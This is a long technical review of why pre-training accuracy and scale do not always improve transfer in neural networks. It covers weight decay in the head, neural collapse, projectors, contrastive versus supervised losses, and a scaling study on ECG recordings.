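Pre-training accuracy and transfer can even move in opposite directions. Abnar and colleagues produced this effect by changing weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, only in the head, the network's final layer. Developers discard the head before transfer, so a setting that makes it worse need not harm performance on the new task.

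Abnar and colleagues raised weight decay step by step in the network's head and kept it at 0.01 elsewhere. Accuracy on JFT rose and then fell, but accuracy on many new tasks kept rising after JFT accuracy had peaked. Choosing the weight decay by JFT accuracy would therefore have produced a worse network for transfer to those tasks. The effect was larger with one example per class than with 20, and it remained when training lasted twice as long. They credit *Scaling Vision Transformers*, an earlier Google study, with first noticing the effect.

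Their explanation is that restricting the head forces the network to store more information in the layers below. They measured the margin, which is how far the correct category's score exceeds the highest incorrect one. As the head's weight decay increased, the margin shrank at the head but grew at the layer just before it. The parameters of the upper layers also grew, while those of the lower layers hardly changed. Training the head more slowly than the rest of the network had a similar effect. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because margins and parameter sizes are only indirect signs of where a network stores information.

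The best weight decay for the head depended on the downstream task. Strong weight decay helped most on tasks where the networks ranked in nearly the same order as on JFT. It pushed information about the JFT categories into the layers kept for transfer, where it was useful for those tasks. On tasks with little connection to JFT, a lower weight decay worked best. Using one pre-trained network for every task therefore loses some accuracy on many of them.

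The experiment is evidence against relying on pre-training accuracy to choose between similar networks. Han and colleagues' later work on weight decay gave similar evidence about pre-training loss in language models. The experiment doesn't account for the ceilings, because the 4,800 runs already included many different settings and the hull followed the best of them.

### Image experiments in which scale kept helping

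*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2021) found that, across 39 image networks, larger models and more data raised accuracy only marginally on ImageNet but much more on transfer tasks and unfamiliar photographs.

In a controlled experiment, ResNets were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on pictures of the same categories from other sources, including objects in odd poses, video frames and images with added blur or noise. Pre-training on 13 million images instead of 1 million, with ten times as many training steps, cut the classification error by 20–30% on most of the test sets. Using a deeper and wider network cut it by 5–20%. Error fell least on frames from YouTube videos. Longer training helped only with enough data. Networks trained for 1.12 million steps did worse than those trained for 457,000,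 unless they had all 13 million images.

To find out what the larger networks did better, the researchers pasted cut-out objects onto plain backgrounds and varied their position, size and angle. With more pre-training data, accuracy varied less with all three. The improvement was greatest for small objects and objects near the edge of the picture.

These gains are consistent with the ceilings because the two papers compare transfer with different things. Djolonga and colleagues use ImageNet accuracy, which was already high and hard to raise. Abnar and colleagues use accuracy on the pre-training task, which had plenty of room to rise because the networks they used to test their curves got only about half the JFT images right. They treat ImageNet as one of the new tasks in their plots. Error on a task can also fall by a quarter while accuracy is still approaching a ceiling. In the illustrative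 curve, raising pre-training accuracy from 30% to 50% cuts the error on the new task by 35%.

The kind of shift also differs. Recognising a chair lying on its side requires many of the same features as recognising one in a tidy photograph, but classifying tissue samples or land use requires other features. Djolonga and colleagues found that none of their 23 robustness scores predicted transfer well to medical images, satellite images or synthetic scenes that test geometry. Networks that were unusually robust for their ImageNet accuracy hardly transferred better than others (a correlation of 0.12).

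Medical images are a harder test of whether scale can make up for pre-training on images very different from the target. Cherti and Jitsev (2021), in *Effect of Pre-Training Scale on Intra- and Inter-Domain Full and Few-Shot Transfer*, compared a ResNet of 26 million parameters with one of 928 million. They pre-trained each with labels on standard ImageNet, on the ten times larger ImageNet-21K, or on up to 873,000 chest X-rays, and then fine-tuned every layer. The first three rows below give accuracy in percent. The last three give the area under the ROC curve (AUC), multiplied by 100. A score of 50 is chance, and 100 means that the network ranks every patient with a disease above every patient without it.

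| New task | Small network, ImageNet | Small network, ImageNet-21K | Large network, ImageNet | Large network, ImageNet-21K | Large network, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 75.9 | 82.5 | 83.9 | 88.5 | |
| Tuberculosis (about 800 X-rays) | 79.8 | 83.5 | 81.5 | 80.8 | 90.9 |
| COVIDx (about 16,000 X-rays) | 76.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.9 | 83.0 |
| CheXpert (large X-ray set) | 84.8 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
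| NIH (large X-ray set) | 75.5 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 79.0 |
| PadChest (large X-ray set) | 76.7 | 81.0 | 79.6 | 83.9 | 75.2 |

On the large X-ray sets, which have roughly 100,000 to 300,000 images each, using a larger network and pre-training on more everyday photographs both helped. The large network pre-trained on ImageNet-21K matched or beat the one pre-trained on X-rays in all three rows. On the tuberculosis set, the large network did no better than the small one after pre-training on ImageNet-21K, but pre-training it on X-rays instead added ten points. This is consistent with a limit on transfer that depends on the pre-training data. Matching the domain doesn't explain the gain by itself, because the small network got no such benefit from the X-rays.

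Cherti and Jitsev found that larger-scale pre-training did not visibly improve results on X-rays when they fine-tuned with only a few examples per class, even if the pre-training data were also X-rays. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy by as much as 20 to 30 points with one or five examples per class.

The X-ray results limit how far the saturation result extends. Abnar and colleagues tested networks with a few examples per class or 1,000 examples in total, and scale did not help on the X-ray tasks either when labels were scarce. With a hundred thousand labels or more, a larger pre-training set still helped on tasks far from everyday photographs. The gains may be levelling off on some datasets. On the NIH set, moving to ImageNet-21K added 5.5 points to the small network and 3.0 to the large one, though on PadChest it added more than 4 to both. Two network sizes are too few to estimate a ceiling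 on performance. Cherti and Jitsev chose their fine-tuning settings with a rule designed for natural images, which may have lowered the X-ray results.

### Later tests, with and without labels

The largest saturation study measured accuracy, which can stay flat while loss still falls. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, fitted both. They trained small Vision Transformers of 2.5 million to 38 million parameters on samples of 5% to 100% of the pre-training and fine-tuning data. Their formula for the loss on the new task is the additive law with a third term:

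$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta} + C\,F^{-\gamma}$$

Here F is the amount of fine-tuning data, C sets the size of the new term, and γ sets how fast it shrinks. Loss and error both fell with diminishing returns, and pre-training data had the largest effect.

The formula helps explain why a few-shot ceiling rises with more examples. If F is fixed, unlimited pre-training data and parameters bring the loss down only to E plus the last term. But because its terms are added, the formula also implies that extra pre-training data lowers the loss by the same amount however many labels the new task has, and the X-ray results suggest otherwise. Yang and colleagues also used networks hundreds of times smaller than the largest in the 2021 collection, so their fits are weak evidence about where large networks level off.

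*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) supports the finding that training settings can affect transfer independently of scale. It compares three optimisers, the procedures that update a network's parameters, on a small ResNet and a small Vision Transformer. Two of them, Adam and SGD, are the usual choices, and Muon is newer. In linear probes on four new tasks, networks trained with Muon did at least as well as those trained with Adam or SGD in all eight comparisons. Of the older two, SGD transferred better with the ResNet and Adam with the Transformer. Some of Muon's advantage may come from better performance on the pre-training task.

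The 4,800 runs included no self-supervised networks, so they can't show whether labels cause the ceiling. Two studies from 2026 suggest that pre-training without labels can also stop improving transfer, at least outside vision. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) covers networks pre-trained on electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity). On each of three versions of the pre-training data, the "Huge" network's average accuracy after full fine-tuning was 1.6 to 2.7 points higher than the "Base" network's. Linear probes improved less consistently with network size, and on one version their accuracy fell from 54.0% to 52.4% between the second-largest network and the largest. Performance on new tasks could also decline during a single pre-training run while the pre-training objective was still improving.

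*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports a similar split for models that learn from molecules written as text. Increasing the training data from 0.7 billion to 2.7 billion tokens usually improved predictions on new tasks, but increasing it to 5.3 billion brought little further gain and sometimes made predictions worse. With more training compute, results after fine-tuning levelled off early, and linear probes tended to deteriorate. The pre-training loss, which measures how well the models predict molecules as text, kept falling throughout, even on molecules from the new tasks. An unfamiliar domain therefore can't be the whole reason the models stopped improving at those tasks.

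## What labels and self-supervised objectives make a network keep or discard

Abnar and colleagues' results do not show whether a saturated network never learned the features a new task needs, or learned and then discarded them. The argument that it discarded them starts with how a classifier's loss treats members of the same category.

### Ten breeds under one label

Suppose a network learns to tell dogs from cats, and the dogs belong to ten equally common breeds. A developer then freezes the network and trains a linear probe on its features to identify each dog's breed. Identifying the breed takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, and the label "dog" provides none of them. If the network gives every dog the same features, it can still separate dogs from cats perfectly, but the probe's accuracy on breeds will be 10%, the same as chance.

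The loss pushes the network toward giving every dog the same features. Let the gap be the network's score for "dog" minus its score for "cat". If five breeds have a gap of 3 and the other five a gap of 1, their losses are 0.07 and 0.45 bits, an average of 0.26. If every breed had a gap of 2, the loss would be 0.18. In general, cross-entropy is a convex function of the features when the final layer is fixed, so replacing every dog's features with the average dog's never raises the average loss on dogs.

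But differences between breeds that leave the gap unchanged don't increase the loss. A network could encode the breed in a direction that the final layer ignores and have exactly the same loss as if it had discarded the breed. So the loss doesn't determine whether a network keeps the breed, and only experiments can show what real networks do.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described an extreme form of this merging. They trained 480 convolutional networks on seven labelled image datasets and kept going after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. Neural collapse is their name for four changes in the last layer of features and the classifier on top of it:

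- The features of all training images in a class shrink towards the class mean.
- The class means become equally long, measured from the overall mean, and spread out at equal angles as wide as possible. With C classes the cosine of each angle is −1/(C−1), so three means are 120° apart.
- The classifier's weights line up with the class means.
- The classifier ends up choosing whichever class mean is nearest.

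The first change is the one that would erase the breeds. It is well established for training images, but researchers disagree about its consequences. Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new images improved during the same phase of training. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that the features of new images don't collapse, even when the images come from the same source as the training images. In some of its experiments, networks whose training features collapsed more tended to transfer worse. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that features collapse even when a network learns random labels, so collapse alone doesn't show that a network has learned anything general.

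*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It reports that collapse extends to new classes drawn from the same distribution as the training classes, and that a linear classifier can then learn to recognise them from very few examples. This is compatible with the worry about breeds. A network trained on many animals may place foxes, which it has never seen, in a tight cluster of their own, which makes them easier to recognise. Breeds are harder because they are subdivisions of a class the network was trained on.

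### Class separation under nine losses

The most direct evidence that merging harms transfer comes from *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, in which Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks for each. They measured class separation as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

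where the numerator is the average cosine distance between the features of two images in the same class, and the denominator is the average over all pairs of images. R² is 0 if the members of a class are as spread out as the whole dataset, and 1 if their features all point the same way. The table gives five of the nine losses, with accuracies in percent:

| Training loss | ImageNet | R² | Car models, linear probe | Cat and dog breeds, linear probe | Car models, fine-tuned |
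|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy (the usual loss) | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
| Sigmoid (a yes-or-no question per category) | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 91.8 |
| Cosine softmax (scores based on angles) | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 91.4 |

With the usual loss, two images of the same class were on average 65% as far apart as two random images. With squared error, the figure was 15%, and a probe for identifying car models lost three quarters of its accuracy. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average probe accuracy was −0.93. Label smoothing and dropout both raise class separation, which also explains the earlier finding that they harm linear probes.

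The nine losses differ in other ways too, so the researchers also varied only the temperature of cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6%, but increased class separation from 0.56 to 0.77 and reduced the car probe's accuracy from 45% to 26%.

The exception was cat and dog breeds, where slightly more separation gave slightly better results. Of the 37 breeds in that dataset, 25 are ImageNet categories, so training on the labels had already made the network separate them. Strong weight decay in the head helped on some of Abnar and colleagues' tasks, and Kornblith and colleagues suspect it did so for the same reason.

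Fine-tuning removed almost all of the differences (last column). Networks trained with different losses had very similar features in all but roughly the last third of their layers. The information about cars was probably still present in the earlier layers, and fine-tuning rebuilt the layers above them. "Discarding" in this experiment therefore means that the last layers drop information, which matters a lot for a linear probe but very little if a developer has enough labels to fine-tune the network.

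### Layers to throw away

If the discarding happens in the last layers, a developer could add extra layers during pre-training and remove them afterwards. Many self-supervised methods already do this with a projector, a small network between the features and the loss. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) added a projector to supervised pre-training in *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining*. They pre-trained ResNet-50 networks on 652 ImageNet categories, mostly living things, and trained linear probes on the other 348, which are man-made objects. For comparison they used BYOL, a self-supervised method that trains a network to match different views of the same image.

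| Pre-training | Probe accuracy after 100 passes through the data | After 300 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, no projector | 55.9% | 54.4% |
| Labels, with projector | 63.1% | 64.1% |
| BYOL, no projector | | 39.0% |
| BYOL, with projector | | 62.3% |

The projector added 7 to 10 points with the same images and labels. It also made longer training improve transfer instead of hurting it. On 12 datasets from other domains, a projector raised average probe accuracy by 5.8 points, but it added only 1.1 points when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on 1,000 examples. This fits the idea that the projector mainly protects the last layer of features.

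It is less clear that the projector works by absorbing the collapse. The features of same-class images did spread out more in networks that had a projector. But Wang and colleagues got about 70% of the gain by inserting only a normalisation step and a simple nonlinearity, which have about 4,000 parameters compared with 8.4 million for the full projector.

In *No Reason for No Supervision*, Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2022) varied the projector's depth and measured transfer as average log odds over 13 datasets. A projector with one hidden layer raised the log odds from 0.25 to 1.15, equivalent to a rise from 56% to 76% accuracy, and left ImageNet accuracy at about 80%. Three hidden layers raised the log odds to 1.33 but lowered ImageNet accuracy by two points. The first gain was partly due to a weak baseline, which used cosine softmax, one of the worst losses for transfer in the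 earlier comparison. Still, several of their supervised networks beat DINO, a leading self-supervised method, on both ImageNet and transfer.

Measurements by Sariyildiz and colleagues complicate this explanation. Training on several small crops of each image brought the features of same-class ImageNet images closer together, yet transfer improved slightly. On the transfer datasets, they found no strong relation between accuracy and how spread out each class was. Sparsity predicted accuracy better. Probes did better on features with fewer values near zero, and projectors made features much less sparse.

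Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, controlled collapse directly. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet categories with a penalty that pushes neighbouring features apart, a fixed projector, and a change to how the network normalises its internal values. They then froze the networks and trained probes on eight other datasets. They tracked collapse with an index of within-class variation that falls as collapse increases. In VGG17, a convolutional network, the changes raised the index from 0.77 to 2.18 and cut average probe error from 49.5% to 41.9%. In a small Vision Transformer, they raised the index from 2.47 to 5.77, but error fell only from 52.7% to 52.6%.

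Even the VGG17 result doesn't isolate the effect of collapse. When Harun and colleagues kept the penalty and the projector but used ordinary batch normalisation, the features were less collapsed than the unmodified network's (1.40 instead of 0.77), but the error was higher, at 52.0%. Reducing collapse is evidently not enough to improve transfer, and the form of normalisation may matter at least as much.

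### Why a network drops what it could keep

The toy example left a puzzle, because a network can encode the breed at no cost to its loss. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) offer a theoretical answer for supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to any two images with the same label. Their argument rests on strong assumptions:

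- Each example is the sum of a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), one irrelevant feature (such as a grass or forest background) and noise.
- The features are at right angles to one another, and all combinations are equally common in the training data.
- The network is linear, and its inputs have far more dimensions than the square of the number of training examples, counting every augmented copy.

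Xue and colleagues prove that some solutions with the lowest possible loss still separate fluffy animals from the rest on new data. But in the solution with the smallest parameters, no linear classifier can separate them better than chance. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is known to tend towards simple solutions in other settings, and they conjecture that this tendency erases subclasses. They have not proved that gradient descent reaches the solution with the smallest parameters here.

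An experiment with a real network supports the conjecture. A ResNet-18 was trained on the 20 broad labels of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and a linear probe regularly tested how well the network's features predicted the 100 finer labels. The probe's accuracy rose for about 200 passes through the data and then dropped, while accuracy on the broad labels never fell. Adding a self-supervised term to the loss raised the final accuracy on the finer labels from 26% to 41%.

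### What self-supervised objectives discard

Self-supervised pre-training can also discard information, even though it has no labels that group examples together. For images, contrastive methods usually make each matching pair from two copies of one picture, altered by different crops and colour changes called augmentations. The loss rewards the network for ignoring whatever the augmentations change. Changing colours at random therefore encourages the network to represent a yellow Labrador and a black one similarly, whereas cropping alone lets it keep the colour.

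The choice of pairs therefore influences which differences the network learns to ignore, as labels do in supervised pre-training. *The Impact of Semantic Pairs on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) replaces the two copies of one image with two different images of the same kind of thing, so the network learns to ignore many more differences. These semantic pairs raised accuracy on STL-10, a set of ten broad categories, by 4.2 points after training on 50 images per class and by 3.8 points after training on 157. Because its categories are broad, STL-10 doesn't test whether such pairs erase finer distinctions.

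Projectors limit this damage too. Without one, BYOL has to make the features themselves match across views, which probably explains much of its drop from 62% to 39% in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

A contrastive network can also fail to learn a feature that its augmentations don't change. It can match two copies of an image among many others using any features that tell the images apart, and the easy ones may be enough. Xue and colleagues call this feature suppression. Under the assumptions above, they prove that if the network's output has too few dimensions for all the features, the smallest solution keeps those that vary most and drops the rest, even if the class is among those dropped. When they added an irrelevant random bit to each CIFAR-100 image, accuracy on the 100 categories was 12% for their narrowest network and 39% for their widest. The wider networks also had more parameters,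 which may account for some of the difference.

A larger output doesn't always help. In a second theorem, the augmentations disturb the class feature but leave the irrelevant features untouched, and there are so many irrelevant features that nearly every image has its own. The smallest solution then ignores the class, however many dimensions it has. Similarly, in practice, when handwritten digits are pasted onto photographs, the background colours can keep a network from learning the digits, particularly if the augmentations never change colours. Recolouring stops the network from relying on the background, but it may also make the network discard useful features such as the colour of a dog's coat.

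Because labels and contrastive learning fail in different ways, combining them can help. On the CIFAR-100 images with the random bit, Xue and colleagues compared accuracy on the broad and fine categories:

| Loss | 20 broad categories | 100 fine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 61.1% | 28.1% |
| Self-supervised contrastive | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Both | 63.9% | 35.7% |

Masked prediction encourages a network to keep local detail, because filling in a missing patch on a dog's flank requires information about the coat's colour and texture and where the light comes from. Its weakness is that it doesn't reward the network for arranging images so that a linear classifier can separate the breeds. The network may encode the breed only nonlinearly, so a low linear-probe score is weak evidence that it lacks the information.

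Even so, masked prediction does organise features by category to some extent. In *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026) measured variation only along the line joining two class means:

$$\tilde V = \frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

Here σ² is the variance of a class along the line between the two class means, and d is the distance between those means. A classifier that picks the nearer of two known class means provably mistakes the first class for the second with probability at most 4Ṽ. If σ is a tenth of d, this probability is at most 4%, however much the class varies in other directions. Variation in those other directions matters when labels are scarce, because it makes the estimated means less accurate.

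Luthra and colleagues trained four self-supervised methods on a subset of ImageNet, including MAE, which reconstructs masked patches. During training, Ṽ fell from 0.5–2 to 0.03–0.13, while total within-class variation fell only modestly. So the networks learned to separate categories without making the members of each category identical. On synthetic images, the directions that encoded colour, background, shape and size became nearly perpendicular, which lets one set of features serve several tasks with little interference.

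This may be why total within-class variation predicted transfer so unevenly in the projector and penalty experiments. Transfer depends on how the features vary along the directions relevant to the new task. The features of a network trained to tell dogs from cats could vary widely among dogs and still be useless for identifying breeds, if all that variation came from pose and lighting.

### Discarded or never learned

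A simpler explanation for poor transfer from labels is that there are too few distinct labels. A network that only has to tell dogs from cats may never learn to measure a snout, so it would have no such information to discard. If so, more detailed labels should help. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) reports that pre-training on the finest labels of ImageNet-21K transfers better to standard ImageNet than pre-training on coarser versions of those labels. The paper also proves, for data with a certain hierarchical structure, that coarse labels teach a network only the common, easy features well, while fine labels also teach rarer features, which help with images where the common ones are weak or missing. In practice, the labels also had to form a meaningful hierarchy and fit the new task for finer labels to help.

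The number of categories in the training data can matter more than the number of images in each. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) compares training collections of three sizes for networks that classify images from a few examples given in the input. The largest gains came from moving from the smallest collection to the middle one, which has more categories but the same number of images per category. Adding images to the existing categories helped less.

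Finer labels can't show whether the network discards detail or never learns it, though, because they would address both problems. Ten breed labels would teach the network about snouts and also stop it from merging the breeds. The two explanations make different predictions only when the labels stay the same. If the network discards detail, its earlier layers or earlier checkpoints should transfer better than its final features, and adding a projector should help. If it never learned the detail, none of these changes should make much difference.

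Most evidence from such tests suggests that supervised networks discard information. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the supervised network without a projector transferred better than BYOL at each of the first four stages and worse only at the fifth and last. Its transfer performance peaked after about 210 passes through the data and then declined. The rise and fall on CIFAR-100 is the same pattern with finer categories.

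But the information that networks discard in their last layers can't explain all of the saturation on image tasks. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the differences between the nine losses that Kornblith and colleagues compared, and it removed most of the benefit of a projector. Yet Abnar and colleagues still found ceilings when they fine-tuned whole networks on 1,000 examples. For those tasks, the pre-training labels or images may never have taught the network what it needed.

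A cleaner test would pre-train on the same images with coarse and fine labels, each with and without a projector. If coarse labels with a projector transferred as well as fine labels, the network trained on coarse labels must have been learning the detail and then discarding it. Any remaining gap would measure what the network had not learned from the coarse labels. Li and colleagues' experiment with 927 labels for heart recordings addresses one part of this question, the effect of the number of labels.

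## A controlled comparison on heart recordings

Published ECG models usually differ in design, size, pre-training data and pre-training task all at once, so ranking them can't show which difference mattered. Li and colleagues pre-trained their main networks on a single collection of recordings, using two designs, each with and without labels. They then measured how OOD loss changed with the number of parameters and the amount of data.

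### Four kinds of network

The collection, called CODE, holds 2.3 million recordings from 1.6 million patients. Its labels cover six rhythm and conduction disorders, such as atrial fibrillation, and each disorder appears in only 1.5% to 2.7% of the recordings. One network design was a ResNet, whose convolutions suit signals with repeating local shapes. The other was a Transformer that reads a recording as a sequence of heartbeats. Li and colleagues compared four kinds of network:

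- supervised ResNets, which predict the six labels
- supervised Transformers, which predict the same labels
- contrastive ResNets, which match adjacent segments of a recording
- masked Transformers, which identify hidden heartbeats

The networks had between 20,000 and 200 million parameters. To vary the amount of data, the researchers trained networks of about 10 million parameters on as little as 0.001% of the patients (about 16 people) and as much as 90%.

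The eleven outside tasks vary in how similar they are to the six pre-training labels. CPSC2018, a set of about 6,900 recordings, is the most similar, since four of its nine categories are also pre-training labels. CSN, a set of 45,000 recordings, also covers mainly heart rhythms and related conditions. PTB-XL, a standard German collection, supplies five tasks: rhythms, waveform shapes, and diagnoses at three levels of detail. The remaining four tasks are less similar. The EchoNext task is to detect structural heart disease, which doctors normally detect by ultrasound, and three tasks from the hospital database MIMIC-IV concern the patient's sex, admission to intensive care, and death.

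### Loss on the pre-training task

The supervised networks' ID loss fell quickly as they grew, then flattened at about a million parameters. The fitted parameter exponents are 0.943 for Transformers and 0.912 for ResNets, so each tenfold increase in parameters removes nearly 90% of the remaining loss that more parameters can remove, and further growth soon makes little difference. Beyond 10 million parameters, the supervised Transformers got worse because they overfitted.

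Data was the bottleneck for the supervised networks. If parameters are plentiful, ten times as many recordings removes about 26% of the excess loss for Transformers (data exponent 0.129) and about 59% for ResNets (0.39). The loss of the self-supervised networks showed no sign of levelling off as either parameters or data increased.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the richness of the task, and the loss from guessing on each task supports their explanation. A network that ignores the recording and predicts a 1.9% chance of every disorder, the average frequency, already has a loss of about 0.09 per label, in natural logarithms. A masked Transformer has to choose among the entries in a catalogue of heartbeat shapes. *Reading Your Heart* (2025), which introduced the Transformer design and the catalogue, gives the catalogue's size as 8,192 entries, so guessing evenly produces a loss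 of 9.0. A contrastive ResNet has to pick a matching segment out of 255 others in its batch, so guessing evenly produces a loss of 5.5.

These numbers also show why we can't rank the four kinds of network by ID loss. The contrastive loss even depends on the batch size, since doubling the batch makes the match harder to find without changing what the features contain.

### How fast loss fell on the outside tasks

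On the outside tasks, the network design had the larger effect on the parameter exponent. The mean exponent was 1.3 times as high for ResNets as for Transformers under supervised pre-training, and 2.5 times as high under self-supervised pre-training. Li and colleagues calculate that a Transformer's parameter count would have to grow 19-fold in the supervised case and 288-fold in the self-supervised case to match the reduction in excess loss that a ResNet gets from growing tenfold.

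Self-supervision had the larger effect on the data exponent. Compared with supervised versions of the same architecture, the mean exponent was 16 times as high for masked Transformers and 4 times as high for contrastive ResNets. The difference was especially large on EchoNext, where the exponent was 0.366 for the masked Transformer and 0.004 for the supervised one. With ten times as many recordings, the masked Transformer would keep 43% of its excess loss and the supervised one would keep 99%.

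The two exponents are more informative than their ratio of 16, because when one exponent is close to zero, a tiny change in it changes the ratio a great deal. If the supervised exponent on EchoNext were 0.008, the ratio would halve, but 98% of the excess loss would still remain with ten times the data.

A network can also have a high data exponent because its loss floor is high. On CPSC2018, the supervised ResNet's loss fell from 0.2963 with hundreds of recordings to 0.1276 with millions, while the contrastive ResNet's fell only from 0.2433 to 0.1895. If both floors were zero, the data exponents over this range would be roughly 0.09 and 0.03. But if the contrastive network's floor were 0.18, its exponent would be about 0.2, higher than the supervised network's, even though its loss fell much less. Calling a network "more data-efficient" because of its higher exponent therefore means only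 that it approaches its own floor faster.

Li and colleagues report that every fitted exponent is positive and conclude that more parameters and more data both improve OOD performance. But their formula doesn't allow negative exponents, so it couldn't have shown the opposite. On PTB-XL's waveform shapes, the supervised ResNet's best loss fell from 0.1917 in the smallest size range to 0.1695 between 1 million and 10 million parameters, then rose to 0.1927 above 100 million. The other three kinds of network also did best at an intermediate size. This may be partly an effect of the test, since larger networks produce longer lists of features, which make it easier for a linear probe to overfit when some labels are rare.

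### Where supervised pre-training overtakes

The losses themselves reveal a pattern that the average exponents hide. With little pre-training data, contrastive ResNets had a lower OOD loss than supervised ones on every task. As the data grew, the supervised ResNets overtook them, but only on tasks close to the six labels. The table gives the best loss in each range of data, with lower values better:

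| Pre-training recordings | CPSC2018, supervised | CPSC2018, contrastive | PTB-XL diagnoses, supervised | PTB-XL diagnoses, contrastive | Sex, supervised | Sex, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 0.3305 | 0.2932 | 0.1024 | 0.0851 | 0.6856 | 0.6262 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.2963 | 0.2433 | 0.0948 | 0.0738 | 0.6879 | 0.5895 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.2360 | 0.2310 | 0.0819 | 0.0736 | 0.6373 | 0.5668 |
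| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.1777 | 0.2249 | 0.0791 | 0.0733 | 0.6372 | 0.5523 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.1375 | 0.2067 | 0.0742 | 0.0711 | 0.5928 | 0.5435 |
| Over 1 million | 0.1276 | 0.1895 | 0.0720 | 0.0689 | 0.5878 | 0.5235 |

On CPSC2018, the supervised ResNet did worse than the contrastive one with fewer than 10,000 pre-training recordings and clearly better with more. The same reversal happened in the same range on CSN and PTB-XL's rhythms. One reason is probably that the labels are rare. A typical sample of 1,000 recordings contains only about 15 to 27 examples of each disorder, while a contrastive network gets a training signal from every recording. With a million recordings, each disorder has at least 15,000 examples.

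PTB-XL's diagnoses include conduction disorders, but also heart attacks and thickened heart muscle, which the six labels don't cover. On PTB-XL, the contrastive ResNet stayed ahead throughout, though its lead shrank from 0.0173 to 0.0031. The supervised network might overtake it with more data.

On sex prediction, the gap did not clearly narrow. A network that always gives each sex a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693, and the supervised ResNet barely improved on that with fewer than 1,000 recordings. With over a million, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct sex was still only 56%, compared with 59% for the contrastive ResNet.

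EchoNext gave a similar result, with the contrastive ResNet ahead at every amount of data. In the last data range its loss was 0.2128, compared with 0.2245 for the supervised ResNet. The supervised figures may contain a copying error, because they are identical for the ResNet and the Transformer in four of the six data ranges. But the contrastive ResNet was also ahead of the supervised one at every model size in a separate set of results, where the researchers varied model size instead of data.

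Supervised ResNets decisively overtook contrastive ones on three of the eleven tasks. On mortality, the lead switched between the two by tiny margins. The contrastive ResNets led in every range on the other seven tasks, though the two were almost level on intensive-care admission from 100,000 recordings on.

Masked Transformers did best at large model sizes on only some tasks, although Li and colleagues also write that they ultimately prevail at those sizes. Among networks with more than 100 million parameters, masked Transformers had the lowest loss on sex, mortality, waveform shapes and intensive-care admission, the last by only 0.0003. Contrastive ResNets were best on EchoNext and on all three levels of PTB-XL diagnoses, supervised ResNets were best on the three rhythm-related tasks, and supervised Transformers were not best on any task.

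### From ID loss to OOD loss

One loss-to-loss curve can describe all networks of one kind only if the ratio of the OOD exponent to the ID exponent is the same for parameters as for data. The supervised Transformers clearly fail this test on PTB-XL's rhythms. Their OOD exponents there are 0.703 for parameters and 0.024 for data, which gives

$$\frac{\alpha'}{\alpha} = \frac{0.703}{0.943} = 0.75, \qquad \frac{\beta'}{\beta} = \frac{0.024}{0.129} = 0.19$$

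Halving the excess ID loss would therefore cut the excess OOD loss by about 40% if done by adding parameters, but by only 12% if done by adding recordings. So to predict the OOD loss, a developer needs to know both the ID loss and how the network reached it.

Li and colleagues nevertheless fitted one transfer exponent κ to each kind of network on each task. For supervised Transformers on PTB-XL's rhythms, κ is 0.162, close to the ratio for data and far from the ratio for parameters. On CSN, κ is 0.088, again closer to the ratio for data (0.10) than to the ratio for parameters (0.37). The fitted κ seems to describe mainly the effect of adding data, which makes sense if these networks had already gained most of what they could from extra parameters.

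The mean κ was 0.466 for masked Transformers, compared with 0.128 for supervised Transformers, and 0.270 for contrastive ResNets, compared with 0.133 for supervised ResNets. The researchers conclude that self-supervised pre-training transfers up to 7.6 times as efficiently as supervised pre-training. There are several reasons to doubt these figures.

Eight of the 44 fitted values are exactly 0.050, two for each kind of network. Independent fits are unlikely to agree to three decimals by chance, so 0.050 was probably the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed, although Li and colleagues don't mention a lower bound. The factor of 7.6 comes from sex prediction, where κ was 0.383 for contrastive ResNets and 0.050 for supervised ones. If the bound had been 0.025 and the supervised fit had again reached it, the factor would have been about 15.

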